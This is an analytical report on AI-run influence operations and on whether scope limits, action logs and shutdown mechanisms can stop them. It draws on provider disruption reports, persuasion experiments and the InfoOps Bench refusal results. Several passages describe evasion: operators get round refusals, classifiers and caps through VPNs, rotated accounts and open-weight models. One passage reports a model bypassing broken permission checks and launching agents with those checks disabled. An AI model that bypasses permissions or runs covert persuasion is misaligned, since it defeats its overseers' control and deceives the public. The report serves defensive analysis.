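# Technical Safeguards Against AI-Enabled Persuasion and Influence Operations

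## What is an AI-run influence operation, and where can it be stopped?

An influence operation is an organised attempt to change opinion or political outcomes while hiding who is behind it or what they want. Governments ran such operations long before the internet. In the 1980s, for example, the Soviet Union spread the claim that the United States had created HIV in a laboratory. By 2016 much of the work had moved to social media, where staff of the Internet Research Agency, an organisation in St Petersburg, posed as Black Americans and as conservative activists. Language models have since made it possible to write such posts with little labour. AI agents are language models connected to tools, memory and accounts so that they can carry out long tasks with little supervision. They can now do much of the remaining work, including keeping up false personas, deciding when a fake account should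 reply, and reporting the results to the campaign operator, the person or organisation in charge.

Three safeguards inside the agent might prevent this. A scope limit restricts the agent's tasks, tools, accounts or volume of activity. An action log records what someone asked the agent to do and what it did. A shutdown mechanism stops the agent by interrupting a run or closing an account. Whether these safeguards work depends on who can see a campaign at each stage and who is both able and willing to end it.

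### Persuasion, deception and coordination

Persuasion, meaning changing what someone believes or does through communication, is lawful and ordinary. Charities, advertisers and political candidates rely on it. It becomes an influence operation when it is concealed. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023) defines such an operation as an attempt to sway what a chosen audience thinks by hidden or deceptive means. The definition deliberately leaves out whether the message is true and who sends it, so a campaign can consist entirely of true statements and still qualify, and politicians can run one against their own voters. Flooding a discussion with other material so that people miss an awkward story also counts, even if it convinces nobody.

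Platforms use the related term "coordinated inauthentic behaviour" for accounts that act together while misrepresenting who they are or hiding the link between them. Meta's *Inauthentic Behavior* policy for Facebook and Instagram reserves the term for sophisticated networks in which false identities are central and the operators work to evade detection or look authentic. Meta applies the rule regardless of content or ideology.

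One case shows why content is a poor guide to whether a post is part of an influence operation. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a group of ChatGPT users, probably in China, who asked for short comments saying that AI data centres were raising household electricity bills. Accounts that OpenAI judged likely inauthentic then posted the comments on X with links to genuine news stories about electricity prices. The users posed as Americans. OpenAI thinks they worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients.

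An American who has just received a higher bill may post the same sentence, and that is lawful political speech. The two posts differ only in who is speaking, who is paying, and whether the neighbours who seem to agree exist. OpenAI is not a neutral party, because the campaign attacked data centres that its business depends on. That is another reason to judge such cases by evidence about the accounts rather than by the opinions they express.

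### What an agent adds to a chatbot

With a chatbot, a person must open an account, paste in the text it produces, read the replies and come back for more, but an agent can take those steps itself. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues), a white paper OpenAI published in 2023, describes agentic systems as able to take actions that consistently serve a goal over an extended period, without their behaviour being specified in advance. It treats this as a matter of degree that depends on how hard the goal is, how complex the environment is, how well the system copes with surprises, and how little supervision it needs. Needing little supervision is probably the most valuable of these to a campaign operator, because staff time limited earlier operations.

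Many agents can also work together. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, define a malicious AI swarm by five properties:

1. The agents keep lasting identities and memories, so that a persona can refer in March to what it posted in January.
2. They pursue shared objectives while varying their tone and content.
3. They adapt in real time to engagement, to signals from the platform and to what people reply.
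4. They operate with minimal human oversight.
5. They can work across several platforms.

Older coordinated inauthentic behaviour relied on repetition, hand-made schedules and rigid scripts, so detectors look for accounts that are too similar to be independent. They have much less to find in a swarm with the second property. It is unclear how much of this exists. Schroeder and colleagues write that one adversary *could* operate thousands of personas. In the data-centre case, people were still typing requests for a model to write comments, though they also asked for code to automate logins and manage interactions across platforms.

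Schroeder and colleagues want defenders to look at the provenance and coordination of posts rather than their meaning, which means no one has to judge what is true. Hard cases remain because real volunteers also coordinate, often in sudden bursts, and some now use AI to help them write.

### One campaign, stage by stage

Suppose a shipping company wants a coastal town to vote against a new harbour and wants the opposition to look like it comes from the townspeople. It hires a contractor whose AI agents run on a commercial model.

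Planning comes first. An agent reads the local press, lists the online groups where the harbour comes up and drafts a schedule. The AI provider, the company that serves the model, can inspect these requests, refuse them or close the account, but an honest campaign consultant asks for much the same things. An indiscreet document more often gives an operation away. The people behind the data-centre campaign uploaded a report on their aims and on setting up accounts that would escape detection. The platform has nothing to look at yet. The state learns of the plan only through an informant, its own intelligence services or a tip from the provider; Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) mentions sharing intelligence with authorities "where appropriate".

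The agent then invents thirty residents, with faces, jobs and views on parking. The provider may see this work too. OpenAI's *Influence and cyber operations* (2024) describes one network that used ChatGPT to write biographies for its accounts. Once the contractor opens the accounts, the platform sees the sign-ups and can demand proof of identity or reject them. The state can pass laws requiring platforms to make certain checks, and can seek account records in an investigation, but it does not ordinarily monitor sign-ups.

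During the writing, the provider sees every draft and the instructions around it, which can reveal more than the draft itself. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes users who told ChatGPT to hide any linguistic clue that they were Russian. Refusals are less consistent. In the data-centre case, ChatGPT refused to write personal attacks on a Chinese dissident but wrote the comments about electricity, which looked harmless individually. If the contractor switches to an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, no provider sees the drafts. Neither the platform nor the state can see them in either case.

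Once the campaign starts posting, the platform can see it. The platform knows when each account was created, when it posts and which other accounts it interacts with. It can also remove posts or suspend accounts. If the agent posts through tools that the provider hosts, the provider can see the commands and block them. If the contractor's own software does the posting, the provider sees only the text its model produces. Officials can read public posts, as anyone can, but learn little about the author from them.

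In the amplification stage, the thirty fake residents like each other's posts, answer real neighbours and write to a local reporter. Only the platform can compare all the accounts and take down the network. If an agent uses the provider's model to choose which posts to answer, the provider may see those choices. Real townspeople who share the posts have deceived nobody, and Meta's policy allows it to leave uninvolved people and communities in place when it removes a network. Taking down the accounts does not remove a story the newspaper has already printed. The state can act against the company and its money more easily than against the message, much of which the townspeople are free to repeat.

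Finally, the agent counts views and replies and writes a report for the client. This stage comes late, but it gives the provider a good view of the whole operation, because progress reports tend to state its purpose. Users in both of OpenAI's 2026 cases asked ChatGPT for this kind of work. In the Chinese case they asked for edits to their work reports, and in the Russian case they asked for Russian-language summaries of Telegram channels. The platform may notice accounts collecting figures and can restrict their access to data. The state usually acts even later. American prosecutors indicted the Internet Research Agency in February 2018, more than a year after the election it had tried to influence.

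Real campaigns repeat these stages many times, and investigators divide them into smaller steps. *Phase-based Tactical Analysis of Online Operations* (Nimmo and Hutchins, 2023) offers a "kill chain", a list of the steps an attacker takes, each of which gives defenders a chance to interrupt the operation. SecurityWeek lists the chain's ten phases, from acquiring assets to enabling longevity.

AI providers can see an influence operation early, but they see only part of it. "We may see it on Claude while the operation is still being built," Anthropic wrote in a passage that the radio station WDBO quoted in September 2026. The Russian campaign centred on the website of a supposed think tank, the International Burke Institute, which carried copied academic articles and an index of national "sovereignty" that flattered Russia. OpenAI's models had not generated the articles or the country reports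 based on the index. The campaign used ChatGPT mainly to write posts advertising them, and OpenAI found the rest of the operation by following those posts. In 2024, it took three companies to piece together one Iranian operation. Microsoft exposed a set of websites, OpenAI traced them to ChatGPT accounts and from there to posts on X and Instagram, and Meta linked the Instagram account to a campaign from 2021.

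### Where the three safeguards come from

Shavit and colleagues include all three safeguards among seven practices for people who build, deploy or use agents. The scope limits block some actions, require a person's approval for others, and include time-outs, after which the agent waits until someone reauthorises it. The log records the agent's actions, which slows the agent less than constant approvals do. Because few users will have time to read the whole log, they suggest that a second AI system monitor the agent. The shutdown mechanism lets the user halt one category of action or the whole agent, along with any sub-agents it has started.

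One of their examples is an assistant that is supposed to buy ingredients for a Japanese cheesecake but buys a plane ticket to Japan. That user is harmed by the mistake, so they would have been willing to withhold approval, read the log or stop the agent. In an influence operation, the user is the campaign operator, who will approve the posts, use the log to track progress and leave the agent running. These safeguards therefore work against an influence operation only if someone else controls them, such as the AI provider or the company that built a service on the model.

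Shavit and colleagues partly anticipate this in their white paper. They suggest that if users are unwilling to stop a harmful agent, the deployer or the data centre should be able to stop it, perhaps automatically when many new jobs arrive from unknown accounts. They also warn that an agent could get round a limit by emailing a person and persuading them to take the forbidden step. They call their practices insufficient on their own.

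Goldstein and colleagues had proposed a broader framework earlier in 2023, after a workshop with 30 experts in October 2021. It focused on models that write text, before agents were in common use. They argued that a propagandist needs four things: a model, access to it, a way to spread its output, and an audience that believes that output. Each is a stage where someone can intervene, for instance by restricting the data or hardware used to build models, tightening usage rules, having platforms and AI providers work together to identify AI content, or teaching media literacy. Scope limits, action logs and shutdown mechanisms belong mostly to the access stage.

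The alternatives are prohibitions and structural measures. A prohibition is a law or company rule that forbids a use and attaches a penalty. OpenAI does not allow access from China or Russia, but the users in both 2026 cases got in through VPNs, which disguise where a connection comes from. A structural measure changes the environment in which campaigns work. Goldstein and colleagues list "proof of personhood", which is evidence that a real human stands behind an account, and provenance standards, which record where a piece of content originated. Such measures can hinder a campaign that nobody has detected, but they also burden every honest user. OpenAI's summary of their study proposes judging any measure by its technical feasibility, social feasibility, downside risks and impact. Goldstein and colleagues did not expect any reasonable measure to fully prevent the use of language models in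 influence operations, but they thought a combination might make an important difference.

### The Breakout Scale

Some operations reach millions of people, though many reach almost nobody. *The Breakout Scale* (Nimmo, 2020) gives investigators a way to compare operations while they are still running. Changes in opinion are too hard to measure that quickly, so the scale tracks whether a message has spread beyond the place where the operator planted it, which Nimmo calls the insertion point. A breakout is the moment when the message spreads organically from there into a new community.

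| Category | What has happened | Example from Nimmo |
|---|---|---|
| One | One platform, no breakout | A Polish campaign on Twitter in 2017 that produced 15,000 tweets in a few minutes and had died within a couple of hours |
| Two | Breakout on one platform, or several platforms without breakout | Spamouflage Dragon, a pro-Chinese network on three platforms whose posts drew reactions only from its own accounts |
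| Three | Several platforms, several breakouts | The "Pizzagate" conspiracy theory before the mainstream press reported it |
| Four | Mainstream media carry the message | Internet Research Agency tweets embedded in a *Los Angeles Times* article in 2017 |
| Five | Celebrities or politicians amplify it | Donald Trump repeating in 2016 a claim about Google that the Russian outlet Sputnik had promoted |
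| Six | A policy response or other concrete action, or a call for violence | The Russian theft and leak of Democratic Party emails in 2016, after which the party's chair resigned |

A rating describes an operation at one moment. The Internet Research Agency had little organic breakout in 2014, reached the top of the scale in late 2016 and had fallen to limited breakout on a single platform by October 2019. A high rating also doesn't prove that an operation had an effect. In May 2016 the agency organised two opposing rallies in Houston and encouraged one side to bring guns, which put the operation in Category Six. Fewer than a dozen people turned up on that side, facing about 60 opponents, and nobody was hurt.

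OpenAI rates its own cases on the scale. It placed the election-related operations it disrupted in 2024 in Category Two and the Burke Institute campaign at the lower end of Category Three. It placed a Chinese-origin campaign linked to false claims of a ChatGPT data breach in Category One.

The scale suits operations that want a large audience. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* (2026) argues that it is less suited to others. Iranian agents who infiltrated small Israeli WhatsApp groups, a case Goldstein and colleagues describe, would score low however well they did there. The pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network would also score low because it has few human visitors. According to Schroeder and colleagues, it appears to publish mainly for the web crawlers that gather training text for language models.

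## How much does AI add to an influence campaign?

The contractor in the harbour example could gain from AI in three ways. A model might argue against the harbour more persuasively than the contractor's staff. It could write thousands of posts for very little money. It could also pose as the thirty residents who seem to agree, so that a real neighbour concludes the town is already against the harbour. Researchers have measured the first much more carefully, mainly because they can test persuasion with a chatbot, a questionnaire and paid volunteers. Most of the evidence on the other two comes from campaigns that were caught.

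### Persuasion in paid conversations

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 76,977 UK adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, chatted with one of 19 language models for an average of nine minutes, and then rated their agreement again. The model was instructed to persuade them to take one side on one of 707 issues. Compared with a control group that had no such conversation, opinion moved by 9.4 points in the average condition.

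The researchers varied the models and their instructions to find out what made the difference.

| Change | Gain in persuasion | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 points | Larger models were more accurate if the researchers had tuned them identically; commercial models varied widely |
| A second model that picks the most persuasive of at least 12 draft replies (open-weight models) | 2.3 points | The share of accurate claims fell by 2.2 points |
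| GPT-4o as released in March 2025 instead of August 2024 | 3.5 points | The share of accurate claims fell by 12.5 points |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence instead of just "Be as persuasive as you can" | 2.3 points | In the newer GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate, against 78% with a different prompt |

Picking replies and retraining GPT-4o are both forms of post-training, the work developers do on a model after it has learned from a large body of text. Post-training raised persuasiveness by up to 51%, and prompting raised it by up to 27%. Personalisation, which many people had feared most, added only 0.4 points, even though some models had information on participants' attitudes, age, gender and party.

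The changes that worked tended to make the model use more checkable claims, and accuracy fell as the number of claims rose. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of methods would move opinion by 15.9 points, with about 30% of its claims inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. Lying in itself didn't seem to help. When they told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

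Picking replies raised the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, from about 6 points to about 9, level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. This matters for safeguards because a campaign operator with some technical skill could get a persuasive model without dealing with an AI provider.

Newer models have since beaten skilled people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) collected 18,978 conversations in which either a person or a model, such as Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4, did the persuading. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had up to three weeks to prepare and could win £1,000. The models beat the debaters by 4.6 points and professional canvassers by 5.9 points. They also raised more money than the canvassers when people were given a £1 bonus and could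 donate some of it to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, talking to a canvasser increased donations by about 7 pence, and talking to the AI increased them by about 21 pence.

The models' advantage came from writing faster and at greater length. Debaters wrote 54 words per reply and took about a minute and a half, while the models wrote 294 words almost at once. When the researchers held the models to human length and speed, they did no better than debaters who had practised against them. Participants were also hardly any more likely to think a persuader was lying when the persuader made more false claims.

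These experiments were mostly about policies, but chatbots can also shift support for candidates (a subject Rozenshtein, DiResta and Rand discussed on the podcast *Scaling Laws* in 2026). Hause Lin, David Rand and their colleagues tested this around the 2024 American election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections, and published the results in *Nature* in late 2025. One conversation moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, opposing voters moved closer to 10 points. The American effect was smaller presumably because voters there had already heard most of the arguments about Donald Trump.

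### Why the effect shrinks outside the experiment

People in these experiments had agreed to talk and expected payment, while someone scrolling through a feed has made no such agreement and can stop reading at any time. The conversational format also differs from a feed. In the 2025 experiments, a conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model, and with GPT-4.5 the gap was 52%. Even those messages had an unusually patient audience, because participants read them as part of a paid task.

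The effects also fade. A month after talking to GPT-4o, participants in the 2025 experiments retained between 36% and 42% of the original shift. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with participants from their later experiments, typically ten months after the conversation. The models' effect on opinion had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. The researchers could no longer detect any effect from the human persuaders, or any effect on donations from the models or the humans.

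A rough calculation shows how much a campaign's effect depends on its reach. Suppose 10,000 people live in the harbour town and 1% of them have a full conversation with one of the contractor's agents. If opinion among those 100 people moves by 12.9 points, the town's average moves by 0.13 points. A model a third more persuasive would raise this to 0.17 points, while reaching ten times as many people would raise it to 1.3. Hackenburg and colleagues similarly argue that in digital media generally, the number of people who see a message varies far more than its persuasiveness.

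The laboratory results still matter, because an agent can hold many conversations at once, and Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that covert operations already use AI to chat with the public. Nobody knows how many people would stay in a conversation for fourteen minutes, the median in their policy experiments, or whether repeated conversations would stop the effect from fading.

Between late 2024 and early 2025, University of Zurich researchers tried to test AI persuasion in more realistic conditions by running AI accounts on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and formally credit anyone who changes it. The accounts posted more than a thousand comments without revealing that AI had written them, and some posed as a rape survivor or as a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. A draft of the results reported that the accounts changed minds at several times the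 usual human rate. The moderators complained that nobody had consented and that the accounts had broken the forum's rules. The researchers replied that the question was important enough to justify the deception and that they had checked every comment, but they decided not to publish after an outcry. The experiment is weaker evidence than it sounds because people who post on the forum have asked strangers to argue with them.

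### Cheap posts and popular accounts

The gain in volume is easier to see in real campaigns. Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, studied a propaganda site with ties to Russia before and after it adopted generative AI. With AI, the site published more articles on a wider range of subjects, and readers in a survey experiment found them about as persuasive as the earlier articles. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, mentions a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, a branch of Russian state media, who used Claude to mass-produce articles.

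More posts do not necessarily mean more readers. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes "Fish Food", an operation involving ChatGPT users linked to Rybar, a Russian network with its own social media channels. The users asked ChatGPT for batches of short comments, which accounts on X and Telegram posted as if from different parts of the world. Some posts drew tens of thousands of views, while others from the same batch drew almost none. OpenAI thinks the main reason was probably the popularity of the posting account.

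This was not a controlled experiment, and the operators may have saved their best comments for their most popular accounts. But the same people used the same model to write all the comments, so the wording is unlikely to explain a gap that large. Nimmo, who investigates these operations at OpenAI, had made much the same argument two years earlier. He said in an interview carried by Michigan Public (2024) that without a credible way to put content in front of people, "you're going to struggle getting it across."

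Running a large campaign still takes people and accounts. OpenAI's report describes a Chinese effort to silence critics at home and abroad that appeared to involve at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts, as well as AI models running on its own machines.

### The appearance of agreement

A fake crowd gives people false evidence about what others think, so its individual posts don't need to argue well. In 2025 OpenAI exposed a Chinese operation it named "Sneer Review", which wrote short comments for TikTok, X, Reddit and Facebook. According to Connecticut Public (2025), the operation often generated both a post and the replies to it, which OpenAI said "appeared designed to create a false impression of organic engagement." Some of its posts praised the Trump administration's dismantling of the US Agency for International Development, and others attacked it. Taking both sides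 makes little sense as persuasion, but it could make a group of accounts look active or start a quarrel.

The persuasion experiments did not measure how well faking consensus works, because each participant talked to a single partner and never saw thirty apparent neighbours agree. The AI swarms that Schroeder and colleagues describe would probably be better at faking consensus than Sneer Review, since each persona could keep its own history and tone. It is not known how many real people would change their minds or just keep quiet.

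### Dark Clark and Bogus Bylines

Most operations that OpenAI has caught reached few real people. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* reported two exceptions in October 2026, one Russian and one Iranian. It placed the Russian operation in Category Five of the six-step Breakout Scale and the Iranian one in Category Four.

OpenAI named the Russian operation "Dark Clark" after Mia Clark, an invented person who supposedly led a think tank called the Social Research Center. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the center claimed to study the Indian diaspora in Latin America. It employed real people in the region, who produced much of its published research and apparently did not know they were working for Russians. The Burke Institute, the Russian front that OpenAI had exposed in August, filled its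 website more cheaply. Of the 36 articles OpenAI sampled from the site, 34 were copies.

The operators behind the center were trying to damage Ukraine's reputation and influence politics in countries such as Argentina and Bolivia. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026) describes several of their fakes. In Ecuador, a TikTok video falsely claimed that the government was using shell companies to recruit citizens to fight for Ukraine, and in a forged recording the Ukrainian consul appeared to insult Ecuadorians. During protests in Bolivia in May 2026, the operators released a recording in which a supposed employee of the state water company claimed that the government was about to declare a state of emergency and cut off water to La Paz. The Bolivian government denied the claim.

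ChatGPT played a smaller part in these campaigns than the headlines suggested. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) explains that the operators mostly used it to write reports to their superiors, though they also used it to create fake leaked documents. In most cases, OpenAI did not see them making campaign content with its models, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). The reports covered pay scales and hiring and firing decisions, which is why OpenAI thinks the operators controlled the center and weren't just watching it.

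OpenAI can see only what people do with its own products, so the operators may have used other AI tools for the recordings or for writing. Still, the operation relied heavily on things a language model doesn't supply by itself, including salaried staff, an institution that looked real and a rumour about water released during a political crisis.

The Iranian operation, "Bogus Bylines", depended more on AI. Its operators invented at least seven journalists and used ChatGPT to edit articles and pitch them to real news outlets, according to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed* (2026). About a dozen small and medium-sized outlets, mostly focused on international affairs and the Middle East, published or syndicated almost 100 articles under the false names. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) notes that the pace picked up after the US-Iran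 war began in 2026. OpenAI thought the activity looked like the work of a commercial firm for hire but did not name one.

The same operators generated bulk social media comments that cast Iran as a victim standing up to bullying, the United States as the aggressor and Israel as an unreliable partner, according to i24NEWS's *Iran-based network used AI and fake journalists to place articles* (2026). When OpenAI investigated the campaigns the two groups had described, those that placed false stories in established media seemed to have reached more people than those that relied on fake accounts. An editor who accepts an article gives the writer both readers and credibility.

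### What engagement figures miss

Many of the Iranian articles drew few comments or reactions, but those counts miss people who read an article without visibly responding. An article on a small foreign-affairs site might matter because a legislator's assistant read it. According to NPR, the internal reports claimed that a false story had drawn a response from a member of the European Parliament. The people writing those reports had an obvious reason to impress their superiors, so outsiders need to check such claims before believing them.

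Small changes in a large audience are also very hard to detect. A common rule of thumb for the number of people a survey needs in each group is

n ≈ 16 × (s ÷ d)²

where s is the standard deviation of people's answers and d is the change the survey is looking for. If answers on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 30 points, detecting a one-point change takes about 14,400 people who saw the campaign and another 14,400 who didn't. Even that gives only an 80% chance of success, and it assumes the two groups were otherwise alike. Investigators of a covert campaign almost never have such groups, so an effect that could decide a close vote might leave no trace in the data.

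High figures are also hard to interpret, because tens of thousands of views may include many people who scrolled past or disagreed. The Bolivian denial shows that officials took the rumour seriously, but it may have corrected the story for some people while introducing it to others. DiResta writes that AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns and that their effect on public opinion remains uncertain. The sample is also skewed, because OpenAI can report only on operations it has noticed, and the best-hidden ones may be among the most effective.

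### Content or distribution?

AI providers would be the obvious place to intervene if influence campaigns were short of persuasive text. Providers could train models to refuse covert political work or to argue less forcefully, but the experiments give two reasons to doubt that this would be enough. Open-weight models can be nearly as persuasive as commercial ones, and a model's persuasiveness comes largely from supplying relevant facts, which honest users also want. Capping the length and speed of replies would remove the model's advantage over elite debaters, but it would also make the model worse at most other tasks, and the contractor would still have the equivalent of an elite debater for every resident at very little cost. The case for having providers work on accuracy is stronger, since the audience seems unable to judge accuracy for itself.

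When AI lets a campaign produce a large volume of content at little cost, the appropriate safeguard is to limit how much one customer can generate or one account can post. Fish Food suggests that these limits would help most when applied to accounts that already have an audience, because an extra comment from an unknown account has little effect. Detecting false agreement requires finding out whether apparently separate accounts are connected, and the platform holds most of that evidence. The editors at those dozen outlets were best placed to stop Bogus Bylines, because they could have tried to confirm that their contributors existed.

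A serious argument against emphasising distribution too much is that agents could take over some of the work of building an audience. Audiences have been scarce because it takes people months to build trusted accounts and contacts with editors. The Iranian operators were already using ChatGPT to pitch articles. If agents learn to build followings as easily as they write posts, content and distribution will become harder to separate, and limits on what an agent may do with accounts and contacts will matter more than limits on what it may write. None of the operations described here had reached that point. In Dark Clark, OpenAI saw relatively little propaganda that its models could have refused to write, but it saw the operators' reports on their staff, their front organisation and the stories they were trying to plant.

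## Can limits on an agent's permitted actions keep it out of influence campaigns?

The contractor in the harbour example needs an agent that will invent thirty residents, write in their voices and post through their accounts. A scope limit could block any of those steps. The AI provider, the platform where the posts appear and the deployer, who builds the agent on the provider's model, can each set one. But in an influence operation, the deployer is usually the campaign operator or their contractor.

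### Kinds of scope limit

The most familiar limit is refusal, where the provider trains the model to turn down certain requests, such as one for a false story about where to vote. The refusal is part of the model, so it applies whatever software the deployer builds around it. But anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model can retrain it to comply.

Classifiers are separate programs that score a user's request or the model's answer, then block it or flag it for someone to check. The provider runs them and can adjust them without retraining the model. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes classifiers that look for signs of a violation, backed by a team that investigates coordinated abuse. Strict classifiers also block some honest users. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the company's cybersecurity classifiers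 will still block some harmless requests.

Tool permissions restrict what an agent can do with its answers. *Through the Chat Window and Into the Real World* (Toner, Bansemer et al., 2024) describes the "scaffolding" around a model, the software that turns the model's text into commands for a browser or another program. Permissions are usually set in this software, which might let an agent read a company's social media messages but not answer them. Anthropic's *Our approach to understanding and addressing AI harms* names communication tools as a possible route to influence operations when a model can operate a computer. But the deployer normally writes the scaffolding and decides which tools to connect, and the provider controls only the tools it hosts.

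Models also occasionally bypass permissions. While monitoring Mythos 5.1 inside the company, Anthropic found rare cases where the model worked around broken permission checks, and very rare ones where it started other agents with the checks turned off. The model was trying to finish the user's task, and these cases made up fewer than 0.01% of the outputs Anthropic monitored.

A stronger restriction would bind each agent to one account whose owner has proved their identity. The contractor could still argue against the harbour under its own name, but its agent couldn't pose as thirty neighbours to create a false appearance of agreement. The platform would have to enforce the restriction, because a provider that binds an agent to one account can't stop someone from copying the text into another.

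Volume caps are simpler. A provider can limit how much text one customer generates, and a platform can limit how often one account posts. A deployer can also cap its own agent, which is sensible if the agent might get stuck in a loop and send the same message 500 times.

The last kind of limit is human approval, where the agent drafts a post and a person decides whether to publish it. This catches mistakes, but campaign operators want to catch mistakes too. Anthropic describes an operation aligned with the MEK, an Iranian opposition group in exile, in which a committee approved content and correctors passed drafts to managers. The operators also gave their shared agent lists of banned words and approved sources, which were in effect scope limits. They used both these limits and human approval to keep their propaganda on message.

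### When every request looks ordinary

Refusals and classifiers work best when a request is plainly harmful, but much of a campaign consists of ordinary office tasks. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) uses the term "gray zone" for requests that could be innocent or abusive depending on context, such as translating a text, modifying code or creating a website. OpenAI says it therefore looks for patterns of behaviour instead of judging single exchanges.

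The two groups of Chinese ChatGPT users that OpenAI exposed in June 2026 made many such requests. One was responsible for the comments about data centres and electricity bills. The other, which OpenAI named "Tech and Tariffs", asked for comments and cartoons criticising American trade and technology policy. The table lists some of their requests and gives examples of people who might honestly ask for the same thing.

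| Request | Someone who might honestly make it | Purpose in the campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Short comments about rising electricity prices | A consumer group | Posts by supposed American householders |
| A cartoon of President Trump about tariffs | A newspaper cartoonist | Criticism of the United States that leaves China out of the picture |
| Code to automate logins on several social networks | A marketing agency with many clients | Managing the campaign's accounts |
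| A list of usernames turned into links for a worksheet | A researcher studying social media | Routine record-keeping |
| Edits to a work report | Almost any office worker | Describing the operation's aims and methods |

A model that refused everything in the first column would be useless to the people in the second. Context distinguished this operation from ordinary use, because the users wrote in Chinese while posing as Americans, and one of them described the accounts as a "water army", a Chinese term for coordinated accounts that flood a platform with comments. A provider can act on evidence like that if the operator happens to reveal it, but otherwise sees only a list of routine tasks.

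A model can sometimes help with part of a request and withhold the rest. The Tech and Tariffs users asked ChatGPT to design a system for monitoring online opinion and downloading material from "key persons". It wrote about 500 words of general advice on storing and managing data but gave no ideas for collecting it. That advice is in any textbook, so it probably did little harm, but the partial refusal was probably only a small obstacle to the users.

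### An agent with a standing mission

By contrast, the agent had ample context in an operation directed by the United Arab Emirates (UAE), which Anthropic reported in September 2026. One user ran Claude as a persona called "Deadshot" on a private platform. A doctrine file, reused in hundreds of sessions, described the agent's work as part of an international effort to "dismantle the Muslim Brotherhood globally," referring to an Islamist movement that the UAE government opposes. The file named senior UAE officials as the intended recipients of the work, and Anthropic linked the operation to UAE officials with high confidence.

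The user ran about 300 inauthentic influencer accounts and created a front organisation that copied the identity of a real Swiss one. They ghost-wrote testimony for two people to deliver at the UN Human Rights Council, with instructions not to mention the UAE in either speech. They also profiled 18 members of the European Parliament and compiled files on UN experts who had criticised the UAE's conduct in Sudan. Anthropic rated the operation Category Three on the Breakout Scale and could not confirm whether the testimony or the files reached their intended audiences.

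A standing file saves the operator from explaining the campaign each day and makes each session a small task within a job the agent already has. It also records the campaign's purpose where the provider can find it. A classifier that read the file together with the day's request would have had far more evidence of the campaign than one that saw only a request to tidy up a speech. Even so, the operation ran for hundreds of sessions before Anthropic banned the account.

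Limits set by the deployer would not have helped in this case, because the user hosted the agent and wrote its instructions, and so could have removed any permission, cap or approval step at that level. A law or standard requiring deployers to add such limits would improve many honest products but would do nothing about this one. Only Anthropic and the social media platforms could impose a limit the user didn't want.

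### Why a cap on each agent does not cap a campaign

Suppose every agent may publish no more than 20 posts a day, which is generous for a person and modest for a machine. If an operator gives each of 300 accounts its own agent, the campaign can still publish

300 × 20 = 6,000 posts a day.

Holding a 300-account network to 100 posts a day would require limiting each account to one post every three days. Most real users would find that limit intolerable, and the operator could double the total by opening another 300 accounts.

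Providers have the same problem when they cap their customers' usage. Anthropic describes one man in Bangladesh who rotated through 29 Claude accounts while producing fake news supporting the Awami League party. He generated at least 1,500 headlines and 300 invented stories. If he spread the work evenly, each account produced about 52 headlines and ten stories over the life of the operation. A cap low enough to limit that output would also limit a small newspaper using the same service.

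A cap still raises costs. To publish 6,000 posts a day, an operator must maintain 300 accounts when one might otherwise be enough, and how much that matters depends on what accounts cost to obtain and maintain. To limit the whole campaign, the cap would have to apply to the operator, which requires knowing which accounts belong to the same operator. A limit inside an agent can't provide that knowledge, because each agent has information only about its own work.

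### How often models refuse

An advantage of refusals is that outsiders can test them. *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025) measured whether models would attempt to persuade people on harmful topics, and found that many leading models would when simply asked. In the plainly harmful categories, Claude Opus 4 tried to talk users into illegal or violent acts in roughly 30% of cases, although Anthropic had instructed it, in published principles, not to encourage such behaviour.

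Quelle, Bright and colleagues (2026) came closer to real propaganda in a more recent test, *InfoOps Bench*. They collected claims from media and official accounts linked to Russia, China and Iran, keeping those that would do serious harm if widely believed and leaving out any that a fact-check had found true. They asked 17 models to write social media content promoting each claim, using four differently worded requests. A model "complied" if its post kept the claim at full strength or made it worse. As a control, they repeated this with harmless political facts, such as France hosting the 2024 Olympics, and with accurate statements critical of China.

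| Model | Complied with state propaganda claims | Complied with harmless political claims | Complied with accurate claims critical of China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9% | 70% | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 13% | 70% | 83% |
| Kimi K3 | 25% | 88% | 24% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44% | 95% | 77% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 63% | 98% | 90% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 67% | 96% | 18% |
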